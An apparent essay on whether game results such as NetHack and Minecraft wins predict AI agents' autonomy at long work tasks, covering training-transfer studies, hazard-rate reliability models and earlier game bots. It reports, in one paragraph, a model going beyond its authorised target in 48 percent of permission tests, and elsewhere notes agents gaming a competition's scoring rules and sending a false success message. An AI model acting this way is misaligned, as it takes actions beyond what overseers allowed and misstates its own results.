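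| Test | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3% | 24.2% | 13.3% |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0% | 17.6% | 49.5% |
| Blocksworld, drawn as a table | 9.0% | 29.5% | 15.2% |
| Blocksworld, described in sentences | 64.7% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 89.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Writing database queries (BIRD) | 25.0% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
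| WebShop | 7.0% | 19.1% | 13.4% |

The two Blocksworld rows involve the same planning, but training on Sokoban more than tripled the score when the blocks appeared as a table and did not raise it when sentences described them. The model had probably become better at reading positions from a layout, since better planning should have helped with both versions. For the dispute over NetHack, this suggests that some apparent gains in planning from game training are actually gains in perception.

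### From games to exam questions

In several studies, training on games helped models answer questions that aren't about games. *Play to Generalize* (2025) trained a model on Snake and a puzzle about rotating objects, and the model improved on questions that combine maths with images. The size of such gains is easy to misread, though, because training on games also teaches a model other things.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new two-player games and added the three hand-written ones from *SPIRAL* (2025). Qwen3-32B played these games against itself, and a smaller model with 4 billion parameters learned from the records. The smaller model's average score on 13 tests of maths, knowledge, logic and tracking moving objects rose from 45.5 to 62.5 percent. Reinforcement learning against a copy of itself then raised the average to 64.9 percent.

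Most of that 19-point rise did not depend on games. When the small model learned instead from the same quantity of the large model's answers to ordinary reasoning problems, it reached 60.8 percent, about 4 points less than with games. When Li and colleagues kept the game records but removed the large model's written reasoning, the score fell to 28.8 percent, well below where it had started. The small model was learning mainly from the stronger model's reasoning. With Mistral-Nemo, another small model, training on ordinary reasoning problems led to a score almost 6 points higher than training on games.

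Training on 23 families of games instead of four raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5 percent, with the number of game records held constant. *Stratagem* (2026) likewise found that training on several games beat training on one in six of nine tests. This is some reason to expect better results from companies that train on thousands of environments than from these small experiments.

### From games to work

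Training on games has produced its weakest results on the tests that resemble work. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 short game tasks and compared it with copies trained on maths and on programming problems. On Reasoning Gym, a large set of generated puzzles, the game-trained model scored 63.5 percent, up from 56.0 before training, while the maths-trained copy scored 62.3 and the programming-trained copy 59.0. Part of the improvement may come from the model finishing more of its answers, since the share that ran out of space fell from 22.6 percent to 6.5 percent after game training.

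The gain did not carry over to tasks outside the puzzles. The model scored 78.6 percent on competition maths before training and 78.4 percent after. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, its score fell from 9.6 to 7.2 percent, and on a harder version it rose from 8.0 to 8.9 percent. Both changes in software repair were small enough that they could be due to chance.

The Sokoban-trained model scored nearly three times as high as the untrained one on WebShop, but most of that improvement came from coping better with an instruction that hurt both models. The instruction required them to write out their thinking in a set format. The trained model scored 19.1 percent with this requirement and 41.8 percent without it, while the untrained model scored 37.9 percent without it. The remaining gain of about 4 points, on 256 tests, could easily be chance.

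Training on one environment can make a model worse elsewhere. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama models on one of four environments and tested them on the other three. In their preliminary experiments, scores in the unseen environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. Training on Sokoban nevertheless preserved ability in a simulated science laboratory better than training on a household simulation did, even though the household tasks looked much more like the laboratory ones. They found that training carried over better from environments that gave the agent more information to sort through and required longer plans. NetHack does both, so it might be a better training environment than most games, but they didn't test it.

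Liu and colleagues also found limits to what practice alone can teach. Their model made no meaningful progress on Sokoban until they replaced the grid of symbols with a list of coordinates. In the science laboratory, it almost never succeeded, even after extensive reinforcement learning, because it had so few successes to learn from. They had to show it expert examples first. A company training an agent for difficult work could face the same problem.

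None of these studies tests what matters most for forecasts: whether extended training on a long game improves performance on long work tasks. The Sokoban training allowed ten moves per puzzle, and the 100 game tasks lasted at most 512 steps. A more useful experiment would train a capable model on full games of NetHack, train a second copy for the same time on something unrelated, and then test both on several days of software work.

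### What a score means after training

A game score is evidence about autonomy only if it depends strongly on general ability. When no model has practised NetHack, the better player probably has better memory, judgement or perception, which may also help at work, but once companies train on the game, it may just have practised more. Cornelisse's network, for example, outscored GPT-6 Astra in Craftax but cannot read a sentence, so its score is no reason to think it could run a project.

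Training can also teach a model to exploit a test's scoring rules. In the 2021 competition, teams had an incentive to raise the scores of their weakest characters, and some kept their agents on the top levels, where fewer monsters could kill them. This protected the score, but it probably also helped make starvation a very common cause of death, since an agent that does not explore runs out of food. A higher score from such training would be poor evidence that the agent could plan ahead.

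Low scores, by contrast, are stronger evidence after training. A model that hasn't trained on the game may score poorly for many reasons, but one that still plays badly after extensive, well-designed training probably lacks something important. The CodeHack runs were too short to test this.

If a small model can match GPT-5 on NetHack's early levels after less than a day of training, GPT-5 probably scored poorly there more because the game was unfamiliar than because of a fixed limit on what language models can do. That weakens any forecast that treats the first few levels as a barrier. We can infer much less from it about the deeper levels, which no trained agent in the study reached regularly and where food, equipment and decisions made thousands of turns earlier matter more.

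Some kinds of work are also easier to practice than others. A computer can play billions of steps of Craftax because the game is fast, cheap to run and scored automatically. Programming comes close, since software can run the tests and report whether the code works. But moving one company's billing system to a new database happens once, and the mistakes may take months to appear. If models need heavy practice in each kind of task, long-horizon autonomy should arrive first in work that companies can simulate and score automatically. GPT-6 Astra's Craftax result is a reason not to take this too far, because the model got more than halfway in a single game of about 2,300 steps.

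## What the first wins in NetHack and Minecraft show

With CodeHack's skills and a day of training, the best small agents got fewer than six levels into NetHack on average. In September 2026, the month those results came out, GPT-6 Astra reached the bottom of the dungeon and came back with the Amulet, using software it had written. In October, Google DeepMind reported that four agents running on its Gemini 4 Argon model had finished Minecraft, also using code they had written.

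### How GPT-6 Astra won NetHack

GPT-6 Astra played NetHack 3.6.7 through a text terminal on Hardfought, a public server, under the name CodexDelver. It played a dwarven Valkyrie, a strong fighter, and ascended on 21 September after 37,140 turns. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Hardfought keeps its own log of the finished game, so the evidence does not depend on Kenny's word. The server also holds the saved games, which enforces permadeath because players can't restore an earlier copy after dying.

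This was the model's third attempt, and it had come close to winning on the first.

The harness the model built had four main parts. It passed on the ordinary terminal screen, with some of the information in a more structured form. It let the model send commands in batches without continuing blindly, as a player holding down a key would. It used helper programs for the tedious parts of play, and it kept the model's notes in files instead of in one long conversation. Researchers had already built most of these features by hand. CodeHack's skills do the job of the helper programs, and Fox and colleagues gave their agents batched actions and a log file. Such designs may have appeared in GPT-6 Astra's training data, but the model chose them and got them working on its own.

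The same model did something similar in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

Kenny also let the model consult references while playing, including the game's source code. The source gives the exact rules, such as what a corpse does to a character who eats it, but not where things are in a particular dungeon, which the program generates at random. Ryan and colleagues report that programmers quickly removed the loophole that let the bot SWAGGINZZZ predict the game's random numbers, so the model could not easily have copied it. A win in 37,140 turns also fits careful play better than that kind of shortcut.

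### The same model on the standard test

GPT-6 Astra's best standard episode had reached 20.61 percent on the BALROG scale, under conditions that differed from those of the winning run in almost every respect:

| | Winning run | Standard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | batches, plus helper programs the model wrote | one action per reply |
| View of the game | terminal screen with some structured information | map drawn in characters and a description in words |
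| Memory | notes in files | the last 16 observations |
| Reference material | open book, including the source code | nothing to consult during play |
| Character | dwarven Valkyrie | set by the benchmark |
| Attempts | three, with a win on the third | five, with a best score of 20.61% |
| End of the game | victory or death | victory, death or a step limit |
| Version | NetHack 3.6.7 | NetHack 3.6.6 |

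The versions hardly differ, and most of the other differences helped the winning run or at least didn't hurt it. The exception is the number of attempts, because five games give more chances of a lucky one than three. The advantage of playing five games is smaller if the model's notes from its first two games were still in its files when it began the third. But GPT-6 Astra met a new dungeon in each game, unlike the agents that Fox and colleagues tested, so only general lessons would have carried over.

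The choice of character may matter as much as the software. NetHack has 13 roles, and players widely regard the Valkyrie as the easiest. Being a dwarf also helps, because an early branch of the dungeon kills many beginners, but many of the creatures there leave dwarves alone. Ryan and colleagues describe the wins by GPT-6 Astra and by earlier hand-written bots as "skin-of-their-teeth affairs" that relied on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly roles. They have an interest in saying so, since their company sells the search software they used to win NetHack far more often. Luck alone also fits poorly with the first attempt, in which two of three games ended in a win or close to one.

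Nobody knows which difference turned a score of about 20 percent into a win. To find out, someone would have to run the winning harness in several series of games, changing one thing in each series, such as hiding the source code, deleting the notes or assigning a random role. Each series would need dozens of games because NetHack results vary so much from game to game.

### What each side can claim from the win

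A language model can keep a NetHack character fed, equipped and alive for tens of thousands of turns without a second chance. People who see low NetHack scores as a sign of real limits therefore have to give up their strongest claim, that a fixed inability to plan or remember rules prevents this. Anyone who argued in 2024 that language models would never do this without a new kind of design was wrong, unless GPT-6 Astra contains such a design.

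The weaker claim that the models are not dependable still holds. One win in three games is compatible with very different levels of skill. An agent that wins one game in 50 would win at least one of three games about 6 percent of the time, and an agent that wins three games in four would lose its first two about as often. The close first game makes the bottom of that range less likely, but the way the news reached the public makes it more likely. Kenny had been trying models since January, other people had probably tried too, and failed runs attract little attention, so the first win that anyone hears about will tend to come from a run that went unusually well.

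The win supports people who blame the test set-up for low scores, because it shows that the standard score was far below what the model could do. But it weakens the idea that human engineers must close the gap, because the model built its own tools.

This changes how a forecaster should treat the elicitation gap. If people have to build the tools, the gap depends on their effort, and a forecaster might correct every model's score by a similar factor. But the correction should grow with the model's strength if models build the tools themselves. Scores from a plain harness will then understate the newest models' abilities most, and will rise more slowly than what agents can do when they can arrange their own work.

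Bots had won NetHack before, though. Ryan and colleagues count two wins before 2020, both on an earlier version of the game. GPT-6 Astra's win is new in that no programmer supplied the strategy, although the model could look up strategies that people had written.

### How four agents finished Minecraft

Minecraft, the game that Crafter simplifies, has no required ending, but players generally treat killing the Ender Dragon as finishing it. The dragon lives in a separate world, the End. To get there, a player must make tools, build a portal to a fiery underworld, collect rare ingredients from the monsters there, and use them to make Eyes of Ender, which open a second portal deep underground.

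*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents beat the game from a randomly generated starting point. Each agent controlled one character by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. A program might walk to a spot and mine every piece of iron within 16 blocks. After each program, the agent read a text report of its position, health, inventory and any errors, then wrote the next one. Half of the programs finished within 33.5 seconds.

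Mineflayer can move a character and dig a hole, but it contains no strategy. The researchers' instructions about Minecraft were a single paragraph that set the goal, left the agents to divide the work and gave no advice on how to play. The agents also had general instructions, the same for every task, to check the result of each action, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory.

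The run lasted 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, 22 percent of which ended in an error, and sent one another 229 chat messages. They died 605 times. Running the model cost about $520 at the introductory list price.

The team had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the underworld within two hours. Bringing the ingredients home took much longer. One agent burned to death carrying twelve portions of blaze powder, and a monster's fireball destroyed another pile of items. The team then needed to find the second portal. An Eye of Ender flies towards it when thrown, so one agent threw two from different places and calculated where their paths would cross. The estimate was 43 metres from the portal room, which lay more than a kilometre from the team's base. The team opened the portal after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

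The agents then spent half of the run on the dragon, which killed them 69 times. Ten crystals on top of tall pillars restore the dragon's health, and guides to the fight usually start with them. Gemini 4 Argon knows a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, but it took until about 21 hours into the run, nearly eight hours after the portal opened, for one of the agents to work out that the crystals were healing the dragon. That agent also found a way to reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and 40 minutes, and killed the dragon 39 minutes after the last one fell. The delay resembles the rotten-food mistakes in NetHack, where models knew a rule but did not apply it, except that in Minecraft the agents had enough time to eventually apply what they knew.

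Faldor and colleagues call this the first complete win by autonomous agents without game-specific tools written by people or a map chosen in advance. Two hobby projects had already reported killing the dragon under easier conditions. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 ready-made tools, though it played on Normal difficulty, which is harder than the Gemini team's Easy setting. The other used a fixed map and Peaceful mode.

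### Whether the Minecraft run tells us about work

Faldor and colleagues argue that complex software and business tasks "demand the same long-horizon coding and multi-agent coordination". The best support for this claim is that the agents were ordinary coding agents using their usual software tools, including version control, a command line and memory that persists when the conversation gets too long.

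They also used these tools much as a good team would. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items, and a function that fixed it later appeared in 655 programs written by all four. The agents also caught some of their own errors. When a program sent a false success message, the agent that had written the program corrected it two minutes later. One second after burning to death, another agent reported that it was coming back with the blaze powder, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Agents that never check their false beliefs, like the ones that waited for imaginary monsters in NetHack, would do badly on a long project, but the Minecraft agents did check theirs, at least when the evidence was in the chat.

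But Minecraft lets players continue after mistakes that many employers would not tolerate. A player who dies comes back to life and can try to recover what it dropped. The team averaged one death every 2.7 minutes, and in NetHack the first would have ended the run. Some of the deaths were deliberate. At one point all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes, because that was the quickest way to leave the End and reset a stuck dragon. Most were accidents, though, and the agents could keep going only because each death set them back just a few minutes and some equipment.

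The game also made it easy to tell whether the agents had succeeded, because the server recorded the dragon's death. A report for a client has no such signal, so an agent may spend days polishing a useless one.

Several other conditions favoured the agents, as Faldor and colleagues acknowledge. On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player. Mineflayer gave the agents data on blocks hidden behind solid rock and on the dragon's internal state, neither of which a human player can see. The four agents took 27 hours, or about 109 player-hours, compared with the 45 hours that people typically take to finish the game's main story. This was also a single run, the first that the researchers launched, so it cannot show how often the same team would succeed.

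The Minecraft run is good evidence that agents can pursue one goal for more than a day when they can retry easily and see whether they have succeeded, as in much programming. The NetHack win is more relevant to work in which an early mistake is permanent, and the agent lost two games out of three in NetHack.

### Counting the losses as well

GPT-6 Astra also tried Minecraft, in September 2026, and failed. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, it got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour test. After a monster called a creeper blew it up, the model spent several hours farming potatoes. The DeepMind run used a different set-up, so we can't conclude from the two results that Gemini 4 Argon is the better player.

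The weekend programming project that Ronacher described the same month also failed, and it used roughly three times as many tokens as the four Minecraft agents needed to kill the dragon. Within a few weeks, one model won a game of NetHack, lost at Minecraft and failed at a long programming project. It had considerable freedom over how to work in at least the NetHack game and the programming project. Anyone who cites the NetHack win as evidence that agents can be left alone with long tasks also has to count the two failures.

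Under the rules of probability, a forecaster's confidence before a test should equal the average of what it would be after a win and after a loss, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a win would raise their confidence, a loss must lower it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance to the claim that agents will soon manage week-long projects alone. They think agents would win a certain game 60 percent of the time if the claim is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. A win should raise their confidence in the claim to 75 percent, and a loss should lower it to 33 percent.

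A win and a loss need not change the forecaster's confidence by the same amount. If the chances of winning were instead 10 percent and 1 percent, a win would raise that confidence from 50 to 91 percent, while a loss would lower it only to 48. A result that almost everyone expects provides little information. Hardly anyone expected language models to win NetHack in 2024, so someone could reasonably have given their failure little weight and still treat the 2026 ascension as important.

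Changing the standard after seeing the result is unfair. Forecasters who ignored the low scores because NetHack is unlike office work have no better reason to cite the win, which took place in the same dungeon under the same rules about death. Those who took the low scores as a sign that autonomy was distant cannot now dismiss the win because it relied on a clever harness, particularly one that the model built. Forecasters should also allow for test conditions in both wins and losses. If a one-command-at-a-time interface excuses a loss, then a beginner's character and access to the source code make a win less impressive.

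The ascension has also made later defeats more informative, because many people now expect a strong model with its own tools to have a reasonable chance at NetHack. If GPT-6 Astra's successors keep dying on the upper levels under the conditions in which Astra won, that will be much stronger evidence of unreliability than o1-preview's failure was in 2024.

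## Reliability over thousands of steps, in games and at work

A NetHack player can make thousands of good moves and then lose the game with one bad one. According to the compounding-error argument, the same problem applies to work, where an agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step may still almost never finish a long task.

Suppose that every step carries the same chance h of a fatal error, and that one step has no effect on the risk at the next. This chance is the hazard rate. The agent gets through one step with probability 1 − h, and through n steps with probability

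(1 − h)^n.

An agent that makes a fatal error once in 1,000 steps gets through 100 steps about 90 percent of the time and 1,000 steps about 37 percent of the time. It gets through 10,000 steps less than once in 20,000 attempts.

GPT-6 Astra's winning game lasted 37,140 turns. For an even chance of surviving that long, a player can make at most about one fatal error per 54,000 turns on average (37,140 divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2). The limit is about one per 16,000 turns for a 10 percent chance and one per 350,000 for a 90 percent chance. Astra won one of three games, which fits a true win rate anywhere from 2 to 75 percent, or between one fatal error per 9,500 turns and one per 129,000.

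These rates are per turn, but Astra did not decide each turn separately, because it sent commands in batches and used helper programs. If each decision covered ten turns on average, the game took about 3,700 decisions, and an even chance of surviving required a fatal mistake rate of about one in 5,400 decisions. A model that had to choose every step separately would need to make fatal mistakes one-tenth as often per decision to do equally well.

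The risk also changes during a game. A new character is weak, and later levels hold worse monsters. If the risk on each turn is small, the player has at least even odds of surviving when those risks add up to 0.69 or less. If the first 2,000 turns held half of that total, even odds would allow one fatal error per 5,800 turns in that stretch, but only one per 101,000 turns in the rest of the game. Most language models have died on the first few levels, so their scores give evidence about the risk near the start but almost none about the risk later.

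### A half-life for work

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's tasks, most of which involve software. Ord assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50 percent time horizon is its half-life. Under this assumption, an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work.

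The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the one at 50 percent:

horizon at p = (50% horizon) × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

Kinniment and colleagues put the 50 percent time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026. If the risk of failure were constant over time, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes.

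Many employers would need the higher reliability figures. In a discussion on Gary Marcus's Substack, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, one contributor argues that 50 percent reliability is transformative when a person checks the output and a disaster when the output goes straight to a customer. The contributor says unattended commercial use requires between 95 and 99.9 percent. The 27-hour agent would reach 95 percent on tasks of two hours and 99.9 percent on tasks of a little over two minutes.

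By the same formula, the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon, so it needs just over six doublings to reach the 50 percent horizon's current length. Ord assumed a doubling time of seven months and got a wait of about four years. With the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports for METR's trend, the wait is about two years.

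### How well the half-life fits

METR publishes an 80 percent horizon for each model, which allows a simple check. The GPT-5 figures below come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread that reports METR's results.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon with constant hazard | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

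Ord thought the first of these close enough, given the noise in the data. The second is harder to attribute to noise, and other measurements differ from the constant-hazard prediction in the same direction. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, whereas a constant hazard rate gives a factor of 3.1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found a factor of at least four for nine of ten recent frontier models. With a factor of four to six, the 27-hour agent's 80 percent horizon would be between 4.5 and about 7 hours.

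METR estimates the 80 percent horizon from the same fitted curve as the 50 percent horizon, so the 80 percent figure depends on the shape of that curve.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Agents did better than the half-life formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The analysis that persuaded Ord used a Weibull curve, which adds one number, the shape, to the half-life formula. A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard rate, and a shape below 1 gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. Zhao reports shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

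Another alternative, from the forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, drops the idea of risky steps and treats a task's length like the strength of a chess opponent. In the simplest version, the agent's chance of success is its 50 percent horizon divided by the sum of that horizon and the task's length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this gives an 80 percent horizon of just under 15 minutes, which matches METR's figure. For GPT-5 it gives 34 minutes, which is still longer than METR's figure.

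The choice matters little near the middle of the curve and a great deal at the end that employers care about. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon:

| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Length as an opponent's strength | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

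Nobody has measured which figure in the last column is right. METR (2026) estimated in a January note that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length. Faulty tasks and scoring errors would also have to stay well under 1 percent. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero. The 50 percent horizons are better measured, but METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut them by up to 20 percent for recent models. The 23-minute figure is therefore an extrapolation, and probably too high.

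### Errors that come in clusters

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but METR's repeated runs show that they are not. On tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks and failed in all six on another third. If the runs had been independent, each with a 50 percent chance of success, all six would have had the same outcome on only about 3 percent of tasks. Across METR's data, according to Zhao's summary of Fithian, all of a model's runs on a given task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if runs were independent.

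Most failures, then, occur on particular tasks that the model cannot do. An employer who can identify those tasks can depend on the model for the others, but retrying a failed task will often not help. If errors were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in four tries 94 percent of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the remaining third of tasks, four tries raise success from 50 to only about 65 percent.

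Clustering also makes the falling hazard rate that Ord reported hard to interpret. Suppose that each task has a constant hazard rate per hour of work, low for easy tasks and high for hard ones. At short lengths, the agent fails many of the hard tasks. At long lengths, it already fails almost all of them, so its average success rate falls more slowly, and the hazard rate seems to drop even though it is constant for every task. Zhao proves that METR's curves alone cannot rule this out. They also cannot rule out a risk of failure that rises as the agent works.

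Zhao gets around the problem by comparing a repeated task with a longer one. If risk per hour is constant, two successes on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind. For all five leading models in METR's first data release, the two successes were more likely, so doubling a task's length lowered the chance of success more than repeating the task did. The results from the second release are less clear. The pattern held for three of the five leading models that allowed the strictest comparison, and for none of the ten when Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

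Errors that build on one another would produce this pattern, but so would tasks that get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person. Zhao notes that only tests of the same task at several lengths could separate the two explanations. If the second is right, NetHack would be hard for a different reason than METR's tasks. Most of its turns are easy, and the difficulty lies in getting through so many of them without a lapse, whereas a 20-hour programming task may be beyond an agent because of one hard problem in the middle.

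### Only unrepaired errors count

An agent that notices a mistake can often put it right. If it repairs a share r of its otherwise fatal errors in time, its chance of getting through n steps becomes

(1 − h(1 − r))^n.

An agent that makes one such error per 1,000 steps has almost no chance of finishing a 10,000-step task if it repairs none of them. If it repairs 90 percent of its errors, it finishes 37 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it finishes 90 percent of the time. Making a tenth as many errors would help exactly as much as repairing 90 percent of them. Predictions that compounding errors will make agents fail at long tasks are therefore very sensitive to the repair rate, which they usually leave out.

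NetHack players can also recover from mistakes until their character dies. A character who has walked into a bad fight can retreat up the stairs, and one who is starving can pray. The rate of one fatal error per 54,000 turns therefore includes only mistakes the player failed to recover from, and a good player may make many more. Since the game waits for each command, a model can also check the map and its inventory before every dangerous move.

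Ord took the good fit of the half-life model as indirect evidence that the agents of early 2025 were poor at repairing their errors at work. The people METR timed seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have fallen to about 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 percent. People may be better at fixing earlier slips, though Ord points out that averaging strong and weak performers together would produce the same pattern.

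METR's researchers also read samples of failed runs. Newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat its mistakes. The newer models still struggled without clear feedback or when they had to search for relevant information.

Programming provides plenty of feedback. If an agent gets each stage of a ten-stage project right 80 percent of the time, it finishes the whole project correctly about 11 percent of the time without checks. If tests catch every failure and the agent may try each stage up to three times, it finishes 92 percent of the time, provided the attempts are independent. Clustered errors would lower that figure, because a stage that the agent cannot do stays undone after three attempts, but the agent would still know from the failed tests where it was stuck.

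The DeepMind team could die 605 times in Minecraft and still win because dead characters return to life. Returning to life helps an agent less if it doesn't use the second chance well, as GPT-6 Astra's potato farming showed.

### Work without an undo

Payments, deletions and sent messages can be as final as a death in NetHack. The original formula applies to them again, with n as the number of irreversible actions instead of steps. Suppose an agent makes 200 payments a day and sends one in 10,000 to the wrong place. It has a 33 percent chance of making at least one wrong payment in a month of 20 working days, and it should make about five in a year of 250 working days. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the payments and on how often the clerks it replaces get them wrong.

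Companies can make many of these actions reversible. They can hold payments for a day, keep deleted files for a month, or save an agent's emails as drafts until somebody approves them. Each of these makes the agent safer to use, but requiring approval also makes it less autonomous. An agent that pauses for approval 20 times a day is not doing the kind of long-horizon work that matters for forecasts.

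The other danger is an agent that takes a drastic step nobody asked for. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a difficult or impossible task and recording whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, released the same year, did so in none of the cases. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI was testing its own models, and an agent with no failures in 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of 3 percent, which is far too high for one that handles payments.

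### Dependability in real work

Published results on real tasks from late 2026 are worse than most people would expect from a 27-hour horizon. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that top its general index of AI capabilities. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

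These results fit METR's earlier finding that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of running automatic checks on it. An agent can pass every test and still produce work that a colleague would send back.

Failures of this kind have little to do with errors compounding over many steps. The delivered work was below standard, but there was no fatal error at step 9,000.

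### Which jobs resemble a permadeath game

NetHack is a fair proxy for jobs in which an agent repeatedly acts alone and nobody can undo any damage it does, such as running a company's payments overnight or administering live computer systems without backups. In these jobs, the agent's worst decision matters more than the average quality of its decisions, so an employer has reason to be cautious about a model that dies in most of its NetHack games.

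NetHack is much too harsh a model of programming, repeatable research and writing drafts that a person will read. An agent could make an error every few hundred steps and still be very useful in this work, which helps explain why time horizons grew so long while NetHack scores stayed very low. A forecaster who applied NetHack's death rate to programming would have been wrong by years.

NetHack is too lenient a test for work whose faults stay hidden. Lost health can reveal a mistake in the game, but an agent that misreads a table while writing a consultant's report may get no such signal and write three more reports from the same table. Winning or losing at NetHack is therefore weak evidence about how well an agent would do such work.

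Permadeath makes it possible to establish a low error rate from a few games. Five wins in a row on fresh dungeons would be strong evidence that a model wins more than about 55 percent of its games, and so makes no more than about one fatal error per 62,000 turns. Few tests of office work could establish a rate that low with so few trials. But the rate would apply only to NetHack, and an employer would have to measure separately how often the model sends money to the wrong account.

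## How well roguelike scores have tracked autonomy elsewhere

A NetHack score helps a forecaster only if systems that play well also tend to manage long tasks elsewhere. But programs that could do nothing else have beaten roguelikes since the 1980s, and language models that could finish hours of software work have died on NetHack's first few levels.

### Programs that win and do nothing else

In Rogue, the game that gave roguelikes their name, the player has to fetch an Amulet of Yendor from the 26th level of a dungeon. *ROG-O-MATIC* (Mauldin, Jacobson and colleagues, 1984) describes Rog-O-Matic, a program written at Carnegie Mellon University to play the game. The program has 12,000 lines of code and applies groups of rules in a fixed order of priority, so it deals with a dangerous monster before it picks up a potion. If the next blow could kill the character, the program usually runs away,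 though never from a dragon, which would burn the character from behind. If it cannot run, it reads a scroll of teleportation.

Over two months in 1983, Rog-O-Matic had a higher median score than all 15 of the university's best players it was compared with, although six of them had a higher best score.

Small language models did far worse than Rog-O-Matic at Rogue in May 2026. *Leaderboard*, an experimental page of results, gives each player five attempts of up to ten minutes and scores the gold it collects. Rog-O-Matic's best score was 923. The best of the five language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 23 at best, and GPT-5.4-mini never scored.

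Much of that gap arose because Rog-O-Matic pressed more keys, about 4,800 per game compared with about 210 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek pressed fewer partly because the software stopped most of its games when its character had stayed in one place for 50 turns. Rog-O-Matic's average score was 91 times DeepSeek's, but only about four times as high per key pressed. None of the models tested was a leading one, so the result is weak evidence about the best models in 2026.

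BotHack, the first program to win NetHack, also ran on hand-written rules. According to the project log in *BotHack*, krajj7 started in March 2014 with code that could read the game's screen. By June the bot explored almost like a human beginner but usually died a few levels down because it had no tactics for fighting. Krajj7 then added rules for eating safe corpses, taking armour from dwarves and identifying unknown objects from their shop prices.

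Pudding farming was the last feature added before BotHack won on 25 January 2015. Hitting a monster called a black pudding with an iron weapon splits it in two, so a patient player can breed puddings and kill them for experience and the objects they leave behind. According to NetHackWiki's *Bot*, players had concluded in most discussions that a bot that could win was possible in theory but tremendously difficult to build. Krajj7 did it in about ten months, with some help from earlier bots' data.

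SWAGGINZZZ, the bot that won NetHack in record time in 2019, worked out the random seed of its game, as its creators explain in Aransentin, Breggan and colleagues' *SWAGGINZZZ* (2019). The public server started each game from one of about 4.3 billion seeds. The creators built a table of roughly 100 gigabytes that linked the starting possessions of one type of character, the Tourist, to the seed that produces them. Once they had the seed, they could run the same game on their own computers and see every random event in advance.

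The bot split the game into phases and tried each one in private copies of the game until an attempt worked, then repeated the successful moves on the server. If a phase kept failing, the character walked into a wall, which used up a random number but not a turn. In the temple that holds the Amulet, the bot tried sequences of jumps without looking at the game until one ended with the Amulet in its possession. The game took 2,087 turns and just over seven minutes, and a person spent most of that time steering the character to a fountain.

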